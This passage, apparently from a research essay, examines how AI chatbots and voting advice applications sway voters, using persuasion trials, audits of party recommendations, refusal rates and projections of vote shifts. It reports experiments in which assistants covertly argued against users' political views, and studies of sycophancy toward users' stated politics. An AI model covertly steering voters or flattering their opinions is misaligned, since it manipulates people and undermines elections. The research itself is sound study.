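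Chatbots do not seem to persuade people through falsehoods. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are not more compelling than truth. A bot that produces as many claims as possible probably runs out of well-supported ones. Unlike the positions shown on a VAA, which parties or editors check, a bot's claims reach the voter unchecked.

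### Votes moved by advice and by argument

In Germann and colleagues' British trial of a VAA in 2024, the top-ranked party's gain in ratings was 6 points out of 100 straight after use and 2 points after about two weeks. These figures are the original gains multiplied by ten to match the scale used in the persuasion trials.

The American and Canadian figures are not directly comparable with the British one. The British trial compared people who saw a ranking with people who did not, whereas the American and Canadian gaps for candidates compare the effects of two bots persuading people in opposite directions. If both bots were equally persuasive, each moved people by half the gap, so the next table uses half of each gap.

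| Treatment | Shift in rating, out of 100 | What remained later | Shift in intended votes, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAA, Britain 2024, paid participants | 6 | 2 after 13 days | 3.7 |
| The same VAA, public users | 3 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Bot for a candidate, United States 2024 | 1.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 after 41 days | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Bot for a candidate, Canada 2025 | 5.0 | no estimate | 4.2 to 4.9 |
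| Bot for a candidate, Poland 2025 | 5.0 | no estimate | 3.1 to 4.7 |
| Bot for a policy position, Britain 2024–25 | 9.4 | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month | not asked |

In a rough comparison, a VAA's ranking moved intended votes more than the American bots did and about as much as the Canadian and Polish ones. This is surprising because the bots were told to persuade and could answer objections, while the VAA only displayed a bar chart.

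The ratings measure different things. The Harris–Trump scale combines two opinions, so a voter who warms to Harris without cooling towards Trump moves only half as far on it. If the scale is roughly

50 + (rating of Trump − rating of Harris) ÷ 2

then a 6-point rise in one party's rating is worth about 3 points. That would put the VAA's effect between the American and the Canadian ones, which fits the voting intentions. The British policy study has the largest figure in the table, but it measured agreement with statements on issues. A voter can come to support rent control without changing party, so this figure says little about votes.

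Most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump, while the VAA's gain in Britain came almost entirely from people without a clear voting intention. In the American trial, the chatbots shifted intended votes by about the same amount among Harris supporters and Trump supporters, so they persuaded some people who had already picked a side.

The main difference is that a VAA bases its recommendation on the user's own answers. It often names a party she already likes, so she has a reason to trust it and may not need to change her mind much. A bot with an assigned candidate has to overcome her objections about half the time. A VAA also recommends different parties to different users, whereas a campaign's bot promotes the same side in every conversation. Even if the two had equal effects on individual voters, they could therefore change a party's vote share by very different amounts.

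The effects of the VAA and the chatbots both fade, though perhaps at different speeds. The VAA's effect on ratings fell to a third of its original size within two weeks, while the chatbots seem to have kept about a third of their effect for a month or more. People may remember an argument for longer than a ranking. The evidence for a difference in speed comes mainly from the British study, which measured opinions on issues, because the American estimate of persistence is too uncertain.

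An assistant could match a voter to a party and then defend the match when she objects. Neither team tested this combination of advice and argument. It might persuade more than either alone, because the recommendation would rest on the voter's own views and the assistant could support it with facts.

### Paid participants and what they knew

In the peer review file that Nature published for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee objected that people who sign up for paid surveys and agree to chat with an AI system may be unusually open to persuasion. The researchers conceded the point and added that campaigns would find it hard to get voters, especially the other side's supporters, to talk to a bot.

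Participants in the British policy study could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. The conversations evidently held their attention, though this does not show that they would have started one unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up such demanding discussions outside a survey. The only direct comparison of paid and ordinary users comes from the VAA, where ordinary users' ratings moved half as far. If chatbots' effects were also halved among ordinary users, the Canadian and Polish shifts in intended votes would be about two points.

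According to the replies to the referees, the researchers told participants that the study was about how humans and AI systems interact and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". They explained the bot's real task only in the debriefing. This counts against another objection, that participants knew the bot would argue with them and may have been on their guard. Nature Asia described them in its summary as "aware that the AI would try to persuade them", but the replies are the better source because they give the wording that participants saw.

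Participants in the trials had reason to consider the bots impartial. A bot that openly belonged to a campaign might persuade less. In their replies, the researchers cite experiments in which people responded equally to arguments labelled as human-written or AI-written, but a partisan label gives readers a stronger reason for suspicion than an AI label does. The trials are therefore more informative about an assistant with a hidden lean than about an official campaign bot.

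A third referee pointed out that a voter gives up nothing by moving from 100 to 98 on a scale. The researchers replied with the figures on intended votes, which answer the objection only in part because people don't always vote as they intend. They did not measure actual votes, because they explained the experiment to participants before election day to avoid influencing the result. In the British VAA trial, a gain of 3.7 points in intended votes shrank to 1.6 points in reported votes by the day after the election, and the bots' effects could shrink similarly.

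In the American trial, 2,306 of the 2,457 people who answered the first questions finished, with no sign that one bot lost more participants than the other. This makes it less likely that dropout biased the comparison between the bots, but it does not show how the 6% who left would have responded. The software did not save their unfinished conversations.

Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, two of the referees, noticed a flaw that may have weakened the effects in the American trial. A Trump bot talking to a Harris supporter had to argue for Trump and also discourage her from voting, which is a confusing combination. The researchers dropped the discouragement in Canada and Poland, where the effects were over three times as large. They accept that this is one possible reason for the difference, along with how much Americans had already heard about Trump and the difference between two-party and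 multi-party elections, but they did not test these explanations separately. In a commentary on the two studies, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Nai and Vargiu warn that persuasion by AI can exploit gaps in what models know.

An ordinary assistant doesn't have a campaign's difficulty in finding listeners, because voters start the conversation. But it hasn't been told to persuade them. Even the Polish bots that received no advice on how to persuade were instructed to argue for their candidate, and they did about as well as the bots with detailed instructions. The effects in these trials are therefore probably an upper estimate for an assistant that only leans towards a party.

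## Tests of what AI assistants recommend when asked for a party

Anyone can check how a VAA ranks the parties, but an AI assistant has no published formula, so researchers test it with invented voters. They describe the views of a voter whose closest party they know, ask the assistant which party she should vote for, and compare its answer with that party. Since 2025, research teams have done this for elections in five countries and for the choice between the two American parties.

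### How researchers build the voters

The simplest test gives an assistant a voter profile that copies one party's positions. For the 2026 Hungarian parliamentary election, the civil rights organisation Liberties used questions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian VAA, to write five profiles, each matching one of the five parties. According to Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, the researchers gave each profile to ChatGPT and Gemini with two prompts. One asked which party the voter should choose, and the other asked for a percentage match with each party, as a VAA would show. They repeated each combination ten times, which produced 200 answers.

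The Dutch data protection authority ran a larger test before the parliamentary election of October 2025. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report that it gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, then compared their advice with that of the VAAs StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Danish researchers based their simulated voters on the answers that real candidates had given to a VAA, according to the University of Copenhagen's press release *Researchers*. Candidates sometimes depart from the party line, so these voters are more realistic than copies of a party programme.

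Atkinson and Saproza compared the advice Gemini gave real German voters with the result of a distance formula, so a miss in their test means only that Gemini and the formula disagreed. If the formula gives two parties match scores of 63% and 62%, an assistant that recommends the second has hardly misled anyone. A miss is a clearer failure when the voter profile agrees with one party on everything.

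In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) measured how a single opinion changes which party an AI assistant recommends. During the campaign for Japan's lower house election of February 2026, they created 36,300 invented voters, each with a gender, a region, a type of area and at most one opinion on one of 12 issues. They tested GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which searched the social network X as well as the web. Several Japanese parties hold the same view on many of these issues, so the test often shows which of several suitable parties an assistant picks.

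### Which parties gain and which lose

In the Dutch test, the four assistants ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one assistant did so in more than 80%, according to *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The assistants almost never ranked the farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democratic CDA, the SGP or DENK first, even when a profile exactly matched that party's views.

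These figures imply a minimum error rate. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election, so if each supplied the same number of profiles, only two in 15, or 13%, belonged to the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA. At least 43% of the recommendations (56 − 13) must then have named one of these two parties for a profile that belonged to another party. For the assistant that named them 80% of the time, the minimum is 67%. The excess would be smaller in an actual electorate, because the two parties were among the largest.

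| Election | Models or assistants | Recommended too often | Recommended too rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat | PVV, GroenLinks-PvdA, JA21 | BBB, CDA, SGP, DENK |
| Japan, February 2026 | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast (two versions) | Communist Party, for left-leaning voters | Other left-leaning parties; Sanseito and Team Mirai when the voter gave no opinion |
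| Denmark, 2026 | Models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families | Red–Green Alliance, Moderates, Liberal Alliance | Conservatives, Venstre, Denmark Democrats |
| Hungary, 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini | no figures | Tisza |
| Germany, 2025 (test published November 2026) | Gemini 3 Flash | AfD | Die Linke, BSW |

The German test gives the most exact figures. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, while the formula recommended it to 19% or 20%, and 15% had reported voting for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5% under the formula. The shares for the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens were close to the formula's. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to voters whom the formula had matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP, and Gemini recommended the Social Democrats to most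 of the voters whom the formula had matched with Die Linke. When Gemini and the formula chose different parties, the two parties were therefore usually on the same side of politics.

The Dutch results are similar, with assistants directing voters on the left towards one party and voters on the right towards another. In Japan, assistants recommended the Communist Party to voters who opposed amending the constitution and the governing Liberal Democrats to those who supported it. In Denmark, the three favoured parties are on the left, in the centre and on the economic right. Across these countries, assistants concentrate their recommendations on a few parties, without a consistent lean to the left or right, and the parties that lose out are mainly those with similar positions to the favoured ones.

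Which party benefits is harder to predict. In the Dutch test, the assistants favoured the two parties that pollsters expected to win the most seats. In Japan, they favoured the Communists, who are smaller than the Centrist Reform party, which also competes for left-leaning voters. In Hungary, both assistants usually matched Fidesz profiles to Fidesz, then the governing party, but often matched Tisza profiles to other parties or left Tisza out. Tisza won the election with a two-thirds majority, but the bad advice may still have lost it votes, since nobody knows how many Hungarians asked for advice or what share Tisza would have won without it.

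### Why different models pick the same party

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the Dutch project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model produces what is statistically probable. For a voter on one side of politics, it names a party that seems a safe choice for that side, and it may not distinguish between parties that agree on most issues. Atkinson and Saproza offer a similar explanation for the AfD results. The party has received a lot of media and scholarly attention, so it probably appears more often in training data than Die Linke does. They also suggest that Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts, for example by treating the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration.

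Media attention cannot fully explain the recommendations. In the Netherlands, the assistants often recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less coverage. In Denmark, the Moderates and the Denmark Democrats first stood in a general election in 2022, yet the assistants favoured one and neglected the other.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the results for Japan to the sources that assistants can read. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, Akahata, on an open website, while the main news organisations block AI companies' software from collecting their articles. In a separate experiment, they asked models to sort 30 web addresses into journalism and public relations, and the models often classed the party's newspaper as journalism. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary of the study, adds that parties will probably start to write for AI systems,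 and recommends that election commissions publish the parties' positions in machine-readable form.

The paper's own figures cast some doubt on the explanation that open party websites caused the lean towards the Communists. If they had, the lean should have been strongest in GPT-5 Mini, which relied most on party websites (the main source type in 42% of its answers). Opposing a constitutional amendment raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points across the models, but the rise was largest in Grok, whose two versions relied most on national newspapers (48% and 41% of answers).

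The design of the test offers another explanation. A voter who gives only one opinion is equally close to every party that shares it, so the assistant has to break a tie. If the Communist Party is the best-known opponent of constitutional change, each model may choose that party regardless of what it finds on the web. A VAA would show the tied parties with bars of equal length. Users who mention several issues would leave fewer ties, so the Japanese figures probably overstate how concentrated recommendations are in ordinary conversations. However, Miyazaki and Hall found the same pattern in newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6) in March 2026.

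AI assistants can leave out local parties because the models have little information about them. Before the Dutch municipal elections of 2026, the data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's assistant. Fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party, according to the technology company Beeble, although such parties often win a large share of the municipal vote.

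### An assistant's opinions are a poor guide to its advice

Many more studies have tested models' own opinions than their advice, but those opinions don't necessarily predict the advice. The Danish researchers measured both and got different results. When the models answered the statements themselves, their answers placed them in the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative. When the models advised invented voters, they favoured other parties, including the free-market Liberal Alliance.

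Tests in Germany suggest the same, though less clearly because they used different models. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) tested three models, including GPT-4o, on the Wahl-O-Mat's statements before the election of February 2025. On average, they agreed 79% with the Greens and 33% with the AfD. Yet the AfD was the party that Gemini 3 Flash later recommended too often.

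A model's opinions depend on how researchers ask for them. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models leaned left on smartvote's questionnaire, but on 48 real Swiss referendums most of them agreed more with the centrist and liberal parties than with the Social Democrats and Greens. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a test for the Swedish election, five of six chatbots took positions closer to the Social Democrats than to the conservative Moderates, and Grok was equally close to both. These studies help show how much models resemble one another, but forecasting votes requires testing the advice models give.

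### Refusals and the companies' rules

An assistant can also decline to name a party. Before the 2024 American presidential election, OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT not to "recommend candidates even when asked explicitly", according to Atkinson and Saproza. In late 2023, Google had promised a cautious approach to election questions. Miyazaki and Hall cite commitments to political neutrality that OpenAI and Anthropic have since published. A commitment to neutrality does not necessarily rule out naming a party, because a match based on the voter's own views favours no party in advance.

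How often assistants decline shows how strictly the companies apply such rules. *LLMs as voting advice machines* tested 12 models on six descriptions of American voters, such as "I am socially and economically conservative". The prompt told each model to answer "Democrat", "Republican" or that it could not assist. The models declined in 51% of 1,440 answers.

| Model | Declined to recommend a party |
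|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 53% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7% |

The models gave 700 recommendations, all of which matched the voter's stated side. This task is much easier than choosing among 15 parties, because the descriptions nearly stated the answer. The models mostly gave recommendations to voters who called themselves liberal or conservative, and declined in more than 80% of cases when the voter agreed with a party on the issues but disliked its methods.

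Refusals can also tilt advice if an assistant helps one side's voters but refuses the other's. The tilt in this test was small, as the models declined 6% of requests from liberals and 11% from conservatives. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the Democrats in ten of its 120 answers (8%) and the Republicans in none, but a single prompt run ten times would produce that many answers.

The wording of the request affects whether an assistant recommends a party at least as much as the company's rule does. Gemini 3 Flash, which declined nearly everything in the American test, made recommendations for thousands of German voters when Atkinson and Saproza asked it to add one to a table of survey answers. In Japan, GPT-5 Mini declined 55% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 66% when the voter had given no opinion. Across all voters, the five models refused between zero and 20% of the time. Voters who give their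 views on the issues, as they do when using a VAA, are therefore more likely to get a party's name. In Hungary, answers from ChatGPT and Gemini often included a statement that they could not tell anyone how to vote, followed by a ranking of the parties. Simon worries that this disclaimer makes the advice seem more trustworthy, which is plausible, but Liberties did not test it on voters.

The Dutch authority wants the companies to block voting advice altogether, and Liberties wants assistants to refer voters to official election sites and established VAAs. The Dutch government took a similar position on voting aids that others build on these models, including one based on Claude. In answers published by the lower house of parliament, it argued that these aids remain unreliable even under very strict instructions (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Blocking would prevent the errors, but it would also withhold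 a party comparison from people who would never open a VAA.

### The same question, a different answer

Someone who enters the same answers in the StemWijzer twice gets the same ranking. Liberties found that ChatGPT and Gemini, when given identical prompts, listed different parties and gave the same party different percentage matches from one run to the next. In the American test, some models changed their answers even at the setting that minimises randomness.

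Advice also changes over time. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They recorded gradual drift and sudden shifts, some without an announced update. The models are now old, but an assistant that passes a test in September may still behave differently in the week of the election.

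Details that a VAA never asks for can also influence the answer. All the models that Cen and colleagues analysed changed their replies to some degree when a user mentioned an identity, such as being a Democrat or Hispanic. In Japan, the models recommended the Liberal Democrats to women up to 7 percentage points less often than to men with the same opinions. Opinions mattered far more, shifting recommendations by 50 to 98 points.

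### Voting advice applications make errors too

These tests use VAAs as the standard, but a VAA's ranking also depends on which issues its editors include. In the earlier four-statement example, party A ranked well ahead of party B. If the editors had kept only the third and fourth statements, both parties would have scored 88%, and another selection could have put B ahead. Atkinson and Saproza see an advantage for assistants here, because assistants' users name the issues they care about.

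Mistakes also arise in deciding where parties stand on the issues. Parties that answer for themselves have a reason to soften unpopular positions, and experts can misread a party's programme. Louwerse and Rosema found that the formula used to match voters with parties strongly affects the StemWijzer's advice.

Researchers could find this out because the method was fixed and public. Outsiders can recalculate every ranking, parties can object to the position a VAA gives them, and the method doesn't change before the publisher can correct a flaw that researchers discover. This limits how long a bias can go unnoticed, though it doesn't make the advice right. With an AI assistant, researchers can see that the AfD comes up too often without being able to say why, as Atkinson and Saproza concede about their own result.

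Their study also contains the best evidence in favour of assistants. For just over half of the German voters, the party that Gemini recommended was closer to their views than the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it was further away. The gain in closeness was 43% larger for people with the least political interest than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. Voters with little political interest or education are also the ones VAAs reach least. But the researchers measured closeness on only three issues, and the distance formula would have done at least as well for every voter because it always picks the closest party.

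### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The share of correct recommendations is a poor measure of an assistant's effect on an election. In a hypothetical electorate, 1,000 people ask an assistant for advice, and each of five parties is the best match for 200 of them. One assistant misdirects 30% of each party's voters and spreads them evenly among the other four parties. Each party loses 60 recommendations and gains 60, so its total stays at 200. A second assistant advises all of party A's voters correctly but sends 30% of everyone else to A. It is right for 76% of users, compared with 70% for the first, yet it raises A's share of the recommendations from 20% to 44%.

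Variation between runs can give an individual voter a poor answer, but much of it averages out over many users. Gemini's nine or ten additional AfD recommendations in every 100 do not average out, because they err in the same direction across thousands of separate cases. Neither does the neglect of local parties by five different assistants, which voters could not escape by switching from one to another.

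Using several assistants helps only if their errors differ. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compared 19 leading models on smartvote's questions and found that pairs of models agreed on 92% of them on average, compared with 89% for politicians of the same party. Models that share opinions may not give the same advice. The Japanese test measured advice directly, and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI all recommended the same party to left-leaning voters. When the voter gave no opinion, GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok named the Liberal Democrats in 41% to 50% of answers, while the other two models mostly declined.

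A VAA's errors also reach all its users, although research on elections has found no party that clearly gained from VAAs. A national VAA has editors who know the country's parties, and its mistakes affect only that country. But the same few AI assistants give advice in dozens of countries, including some where, as the Danish researchers point out, nobody knows how well the models understand local politics.

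None of these tests showed the advice to real voters, so they did not measure whether anyone would believe it. The researchers also wrote complete and consistent profiles, which few people would type into a chat window. A Dutch Christian Democrat may dismiss a recommendation to vote for the PVV. Advice to vote for a party close to the voter's own is harder to recognise as wrong, and most of Gemini's errors in Germany were of this kind. The experiments with EuroMPmatch and MyVoteChoice suggest that some voters would follow such advice.

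## From effects on users to shifts in election results

A short formula combines the findings on reach, on the effect of advice and on which parties the advice names.

Let r be the reach, the share of all voters who get a recommendation from an assistant or a VAA. A share m of these advised voters replace their own choice with the recommended party. For any one party, a is the share of recommendations that name it, and v is the share of advised voters who would have voted for it without advice.

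The party gains votes from people whose advice names it but who had another party in mind, and it loses supporters whose advice names a rival. Let b be the share of advised voters who already favour the party and whose advice also names it. The gain is then m × (a − b) and the loss is m × (v − b). Subtracting the loss from the gain removes b:

m × (a − b) − m × (v − b) = m × (a − v)

Multiplying by the reach gives the change in the party's share of all votes:

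net shift = r × m × (a − v)

If a equals v, the net shift is zero however many votes move. For example, suppose there are a million voters and five parties with 20% support each. Half the voters consult an assistant that names each party equally often, regardless of which party the user already supports, and 3% of them follow the advice. Of these 15,000 people, 3,000 would have voted for the advised party anyway. The other 12,000 switch parties, but each party gains and loses 2,400 votes.

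The formula assumes that all advised voters are equally likely to follow the advice, whichever party they favour or are advised to choose. In practice, undecided voters follow it more often, and some parties have more loyal supporters than others. Suppose a party has 20% support and is recommended to 20% of advised voters, but half of its supporters are advised to vote for someone else. If 3% of the other parties' voters who are advised to switch to this party do so, and only 1% of its own supporters who are advised to leave do, the party gains 0.3 points among advised voters and loses 0.1. Equal shares of advice and support therefore don't guarantee a neutral effect.

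### Four cases for a party with 20% support

| Reach (r) | Advised voters who follow the advice (m) | Advice that names the party (a) | All voters who follow the advice (r × m) | Net shift to the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 3% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.12 points |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 1.5% | 0.45 points |
| 13% | 10% | 100% | 1.3% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 10% | 100% | 5% | 4.0 points |

The net shift in the first row, for example, is 0.13 × 0.03 × (0.50 − 0.20), or 0.12 percentage points. The shift in the third row is about nine times as large, with the same number of users.

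The lower reach is the share of eligible British voters who had asked a chatbot about politics in the weeks before the 2024 election. This figure is generous because most of them had probably not asked for a recommendation. Using the roughly 3% of American adults who looked to chatbots for suggestions on how to choose instead lowers the estimate in the first case to 0.03 points. The higher reach is what VAAs have achieved in the Netherlands and Scandinavia, and no survey has found assistants close to it.

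The values of m need more care, because trials of VAAs do not measure m directly. They report how much more often people vote for their top-ranked party when they have seen the ranking, and that rise leaves out users who would have chosen the party anyway. If s is the share of such users, then

measured rise = m × (1 − s), so m = measured rise ÷ (1 − s)

Economists use the same correction when they calculate a persuasion rate, the share of people a message wins over among those it could still win over. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric that blames opponents, sets out the standard version. The rate depends heavily on reach, so in that study the same effect on donations implies a persuasion rate of 0.94% if the message reached everyone and about 9.45% if it reached a tenth of people.

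In the Danish study of how people use a results page, some participants already intended to vote for a particular party, and the VAA ranked that party first for about a quarter of them. With s at 25%, the 3.7-point rise that Germann and colleagues measured straight after use gives an m of 4.9%, and the 1.6-point rise that remained after the election gives 2.1%. An m of 3% lies between these values but is probably too high for ordinary users, whose ratings moved half as far as those of the paid participants.

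The 10% comes from the bots told to persuade. When two opposing bots are equally effective, one raises its candidate's share by m × (1 − v) and the other lowers it by m × v, so the gap between them is m. The gap was 6 to 10 points in Canada and in the first round in Poland, and 2 to 3 points in the United States. These results are based on voting intentions recorded minutes after a conversation, so 10% is a ceiling for most elections.

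No party has averaged half of all advice in any national test. The four assistants in the Dutch test gave the PVV 30% of their advice. All advice would name one party only if somebody had built or instructed an assistant to recommend that party, and every voter who asked for advice used that assistant or one like it.

Researchers have measured a lean in Gemini's advice to German voters. Gemini named the AfD to 29% of people, and 15% of the whole group had voted for the party, so a − v is 14 points. With an m of 3%, the AfD would gain 0.05 points at a reach of 13% and 0.2 points at a reach of 50%. The distance formula, which works like a VAA, named the AfD to 19% or 20%. Advice that followed the formula exactly would therefore also have helped the party, by about 0.07 points at a reach of 50%.

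These figures also imply that the finding that no party gained when smartvote spread through Switzerland does not rule out a biased VAA of ordinary strength. With a reach of 17% and an m of 3%, even a lean of 30 points would have added only 0.15 points to a party's share. The interval Benesch and colleagues estimated for the Swiss People's Party spans more than four points, which is too wide to detect an effect that small.

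### What campaigns achieve and what they pay

Campaigns have to reach people before they can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and points out that most research on chatbots covers only acceptance. In the terms used here, that research measures m and assumes r.

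The researchers first measured acceptance in a trial with 5,198 people. Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Support immediately rose by about 13 points in both groups and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In a second trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

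The researchers then tested whether people would talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a conversation with one. Of the 8,253 people who saw an advertisement, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, or less than 1%. The researchers estimate that reaching 130 million American adults with such advertisements would yield 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people who saw them.

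The researchers calculate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising, but their assumptions favour the chatbot. They asked 12 experts how much of a survey effect survives in a real campaign, and the median answer was 14%. They applied the lowest answer, 1%, to the advertisements but let the chatbot keep its full survey effect, and they acknowledge both choices. If 14% of the effect survived, an advertisement that costs five cents per view and has a lasting survey effect of 5 points would persuade a voter for about $7.

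The discount also affects how advertising compares with voting advice. An advertisement would shift support among its viewers by 0.05 points if its effect is discounted to 1%, and by 0.7 points if it is discounted to 14%. In the first two cases of the table, advice produces a net shift of 0.9 points among the people who receive it (3% × 30 points). Per person reached, a strongly skewed assistant might therefore have slightly more effect than advertising or many times more, depending on which expert is right. The advertising figures measure support for a policy, which probably shifts more easily than votes.

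*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) put the Harris bot's 3.9-point effect at roughly four times that of an average political advertisement. On the fairer estimate of 1.4 points, which is half the gap between the two opposing bots, the effect would be only about one and a half times that of an average advertisement.

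Canvassing raises turnout by at most a few percentage points among the people reached, and its effect on vote choice in general elections is usually minimal. In text conversations, AI does better than the people campaigns hire. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm. But canvassers normally go to voters' doors, whereas voters have to open an app to talk to an AI assistant.

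### The turnout projections that trials did not confirm

Researchers have used VAAs' effects on users to project changes in national turnout. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz list projected increases of 0.7 percentage points in Germany in 2009, 1.2 in Switzerland in 2007, and 4.4 and 6.8 in the Netherlands in 2006 and 2012. The calculation resembles the formula above, with reach multiplied by the effect on each user's probability of voting.

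The estimated effect on each user was the weak point, because it came from surveys that compared users with non-users. Garzia and colleagues pooled 12 election studies and found that VAA users were 9.5 percentage points more likely to vote than non-users, after adjusting for age, education, interest in politics and earlier turnout. If 40% of the electorate used a VAA, an effect of that size would add 3.8 points to national turnout.

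Most trials found no such gain. The largest does not rule out a gain of three or four points among users, which would be at most two points nationally in a country where half the electorate uses a VAA. The two Dutch projections are therefore very likely too high. The German and Swiss projections fall within the trials' margins of error, as does zero effect.

### Where assistants could have more influence than VAAs

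Voters use a VAA once or a few times before an election, but they may use an AI assistant every day. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the added effect of repeated use. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot platform they had built, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

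For eight weeks, one group used an assistant that argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everybody, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and at the end, one of them had a single conversation with a bot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a hypothetical ballot proposal for $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to vote shifts of 1 point (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the hidden effect built up over time. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the arguments heard them more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

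The subject rarely came up, even though the researchers had picked one close to everyday worries about money and work. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% had encountered it. Even among people who heard the assigned argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so the subject's rarity explains only part of the gap. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a discussion of the subject.

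Hidden persuasion reaches more people than advice, because it can affect everyone who uses the assistant for any purpose. If half of all voters used an assistant that moved its users by one point, the net shift would be half a point, about as much as in the second case of the table. That estimate is probably too high for an election, because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent races. The company would also risk losing users, because participants rated the modified assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

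Their trial also measured trust in the platform, which rose on average from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. The hidden arguments then had a larger effect on people who trusted the platform (0.060 standard deviations) than on people who did not (0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). By the next election, some people will have used an assistant for years rather than four weeks.

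The best evidence that assistants could influence voters more than voting advice applications do is the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that open conversation with AI is more persuasive than written messages. Later trials against human experts suggest that one reason is how much the AI writes, which was 294 words per reply compared with the experts' 54. In those trials, AI systems moved opinions on British policy issues 4.6 points further than debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

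When limited to replies of human length, sent at human speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage therefore comes largely from how much information it supplies. A VAA's results page contains little argument, and most users hardly look beyond the ranking.

Memory could make an assistant more persuasive, but also more likely to agree with the user. An assistant that remembers a user's job, family and worries can choose arguments that fit her, although personal details added little in the British persuasion trials. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement with users, though not in every model, and *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' political stances shift with the opinions and identities that users disclose.

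If an assistant always named the party its user already favoured, a would equal v for every party and the net shift would be zero. It would still affect the result indirectly, by helping parties keep supporters they would otherwise have lost during the campaign.

Unlike an ordinary VAA, an assistant can also take account of who is likely to win. In Britain, tactical voting seems to have reduced the VAA's effect by almost half. The Los Angeles voter whom The Philadelphia Inquirer interviewed wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from reaching the second round of the mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the city council member Nithya Raman. Voters have less reason to depart from a recommendation that already takes account of tactics. But such a recommendation also depends on the assistant's reading of the race, and in this case both Bass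 and Raman advanced to the second round.

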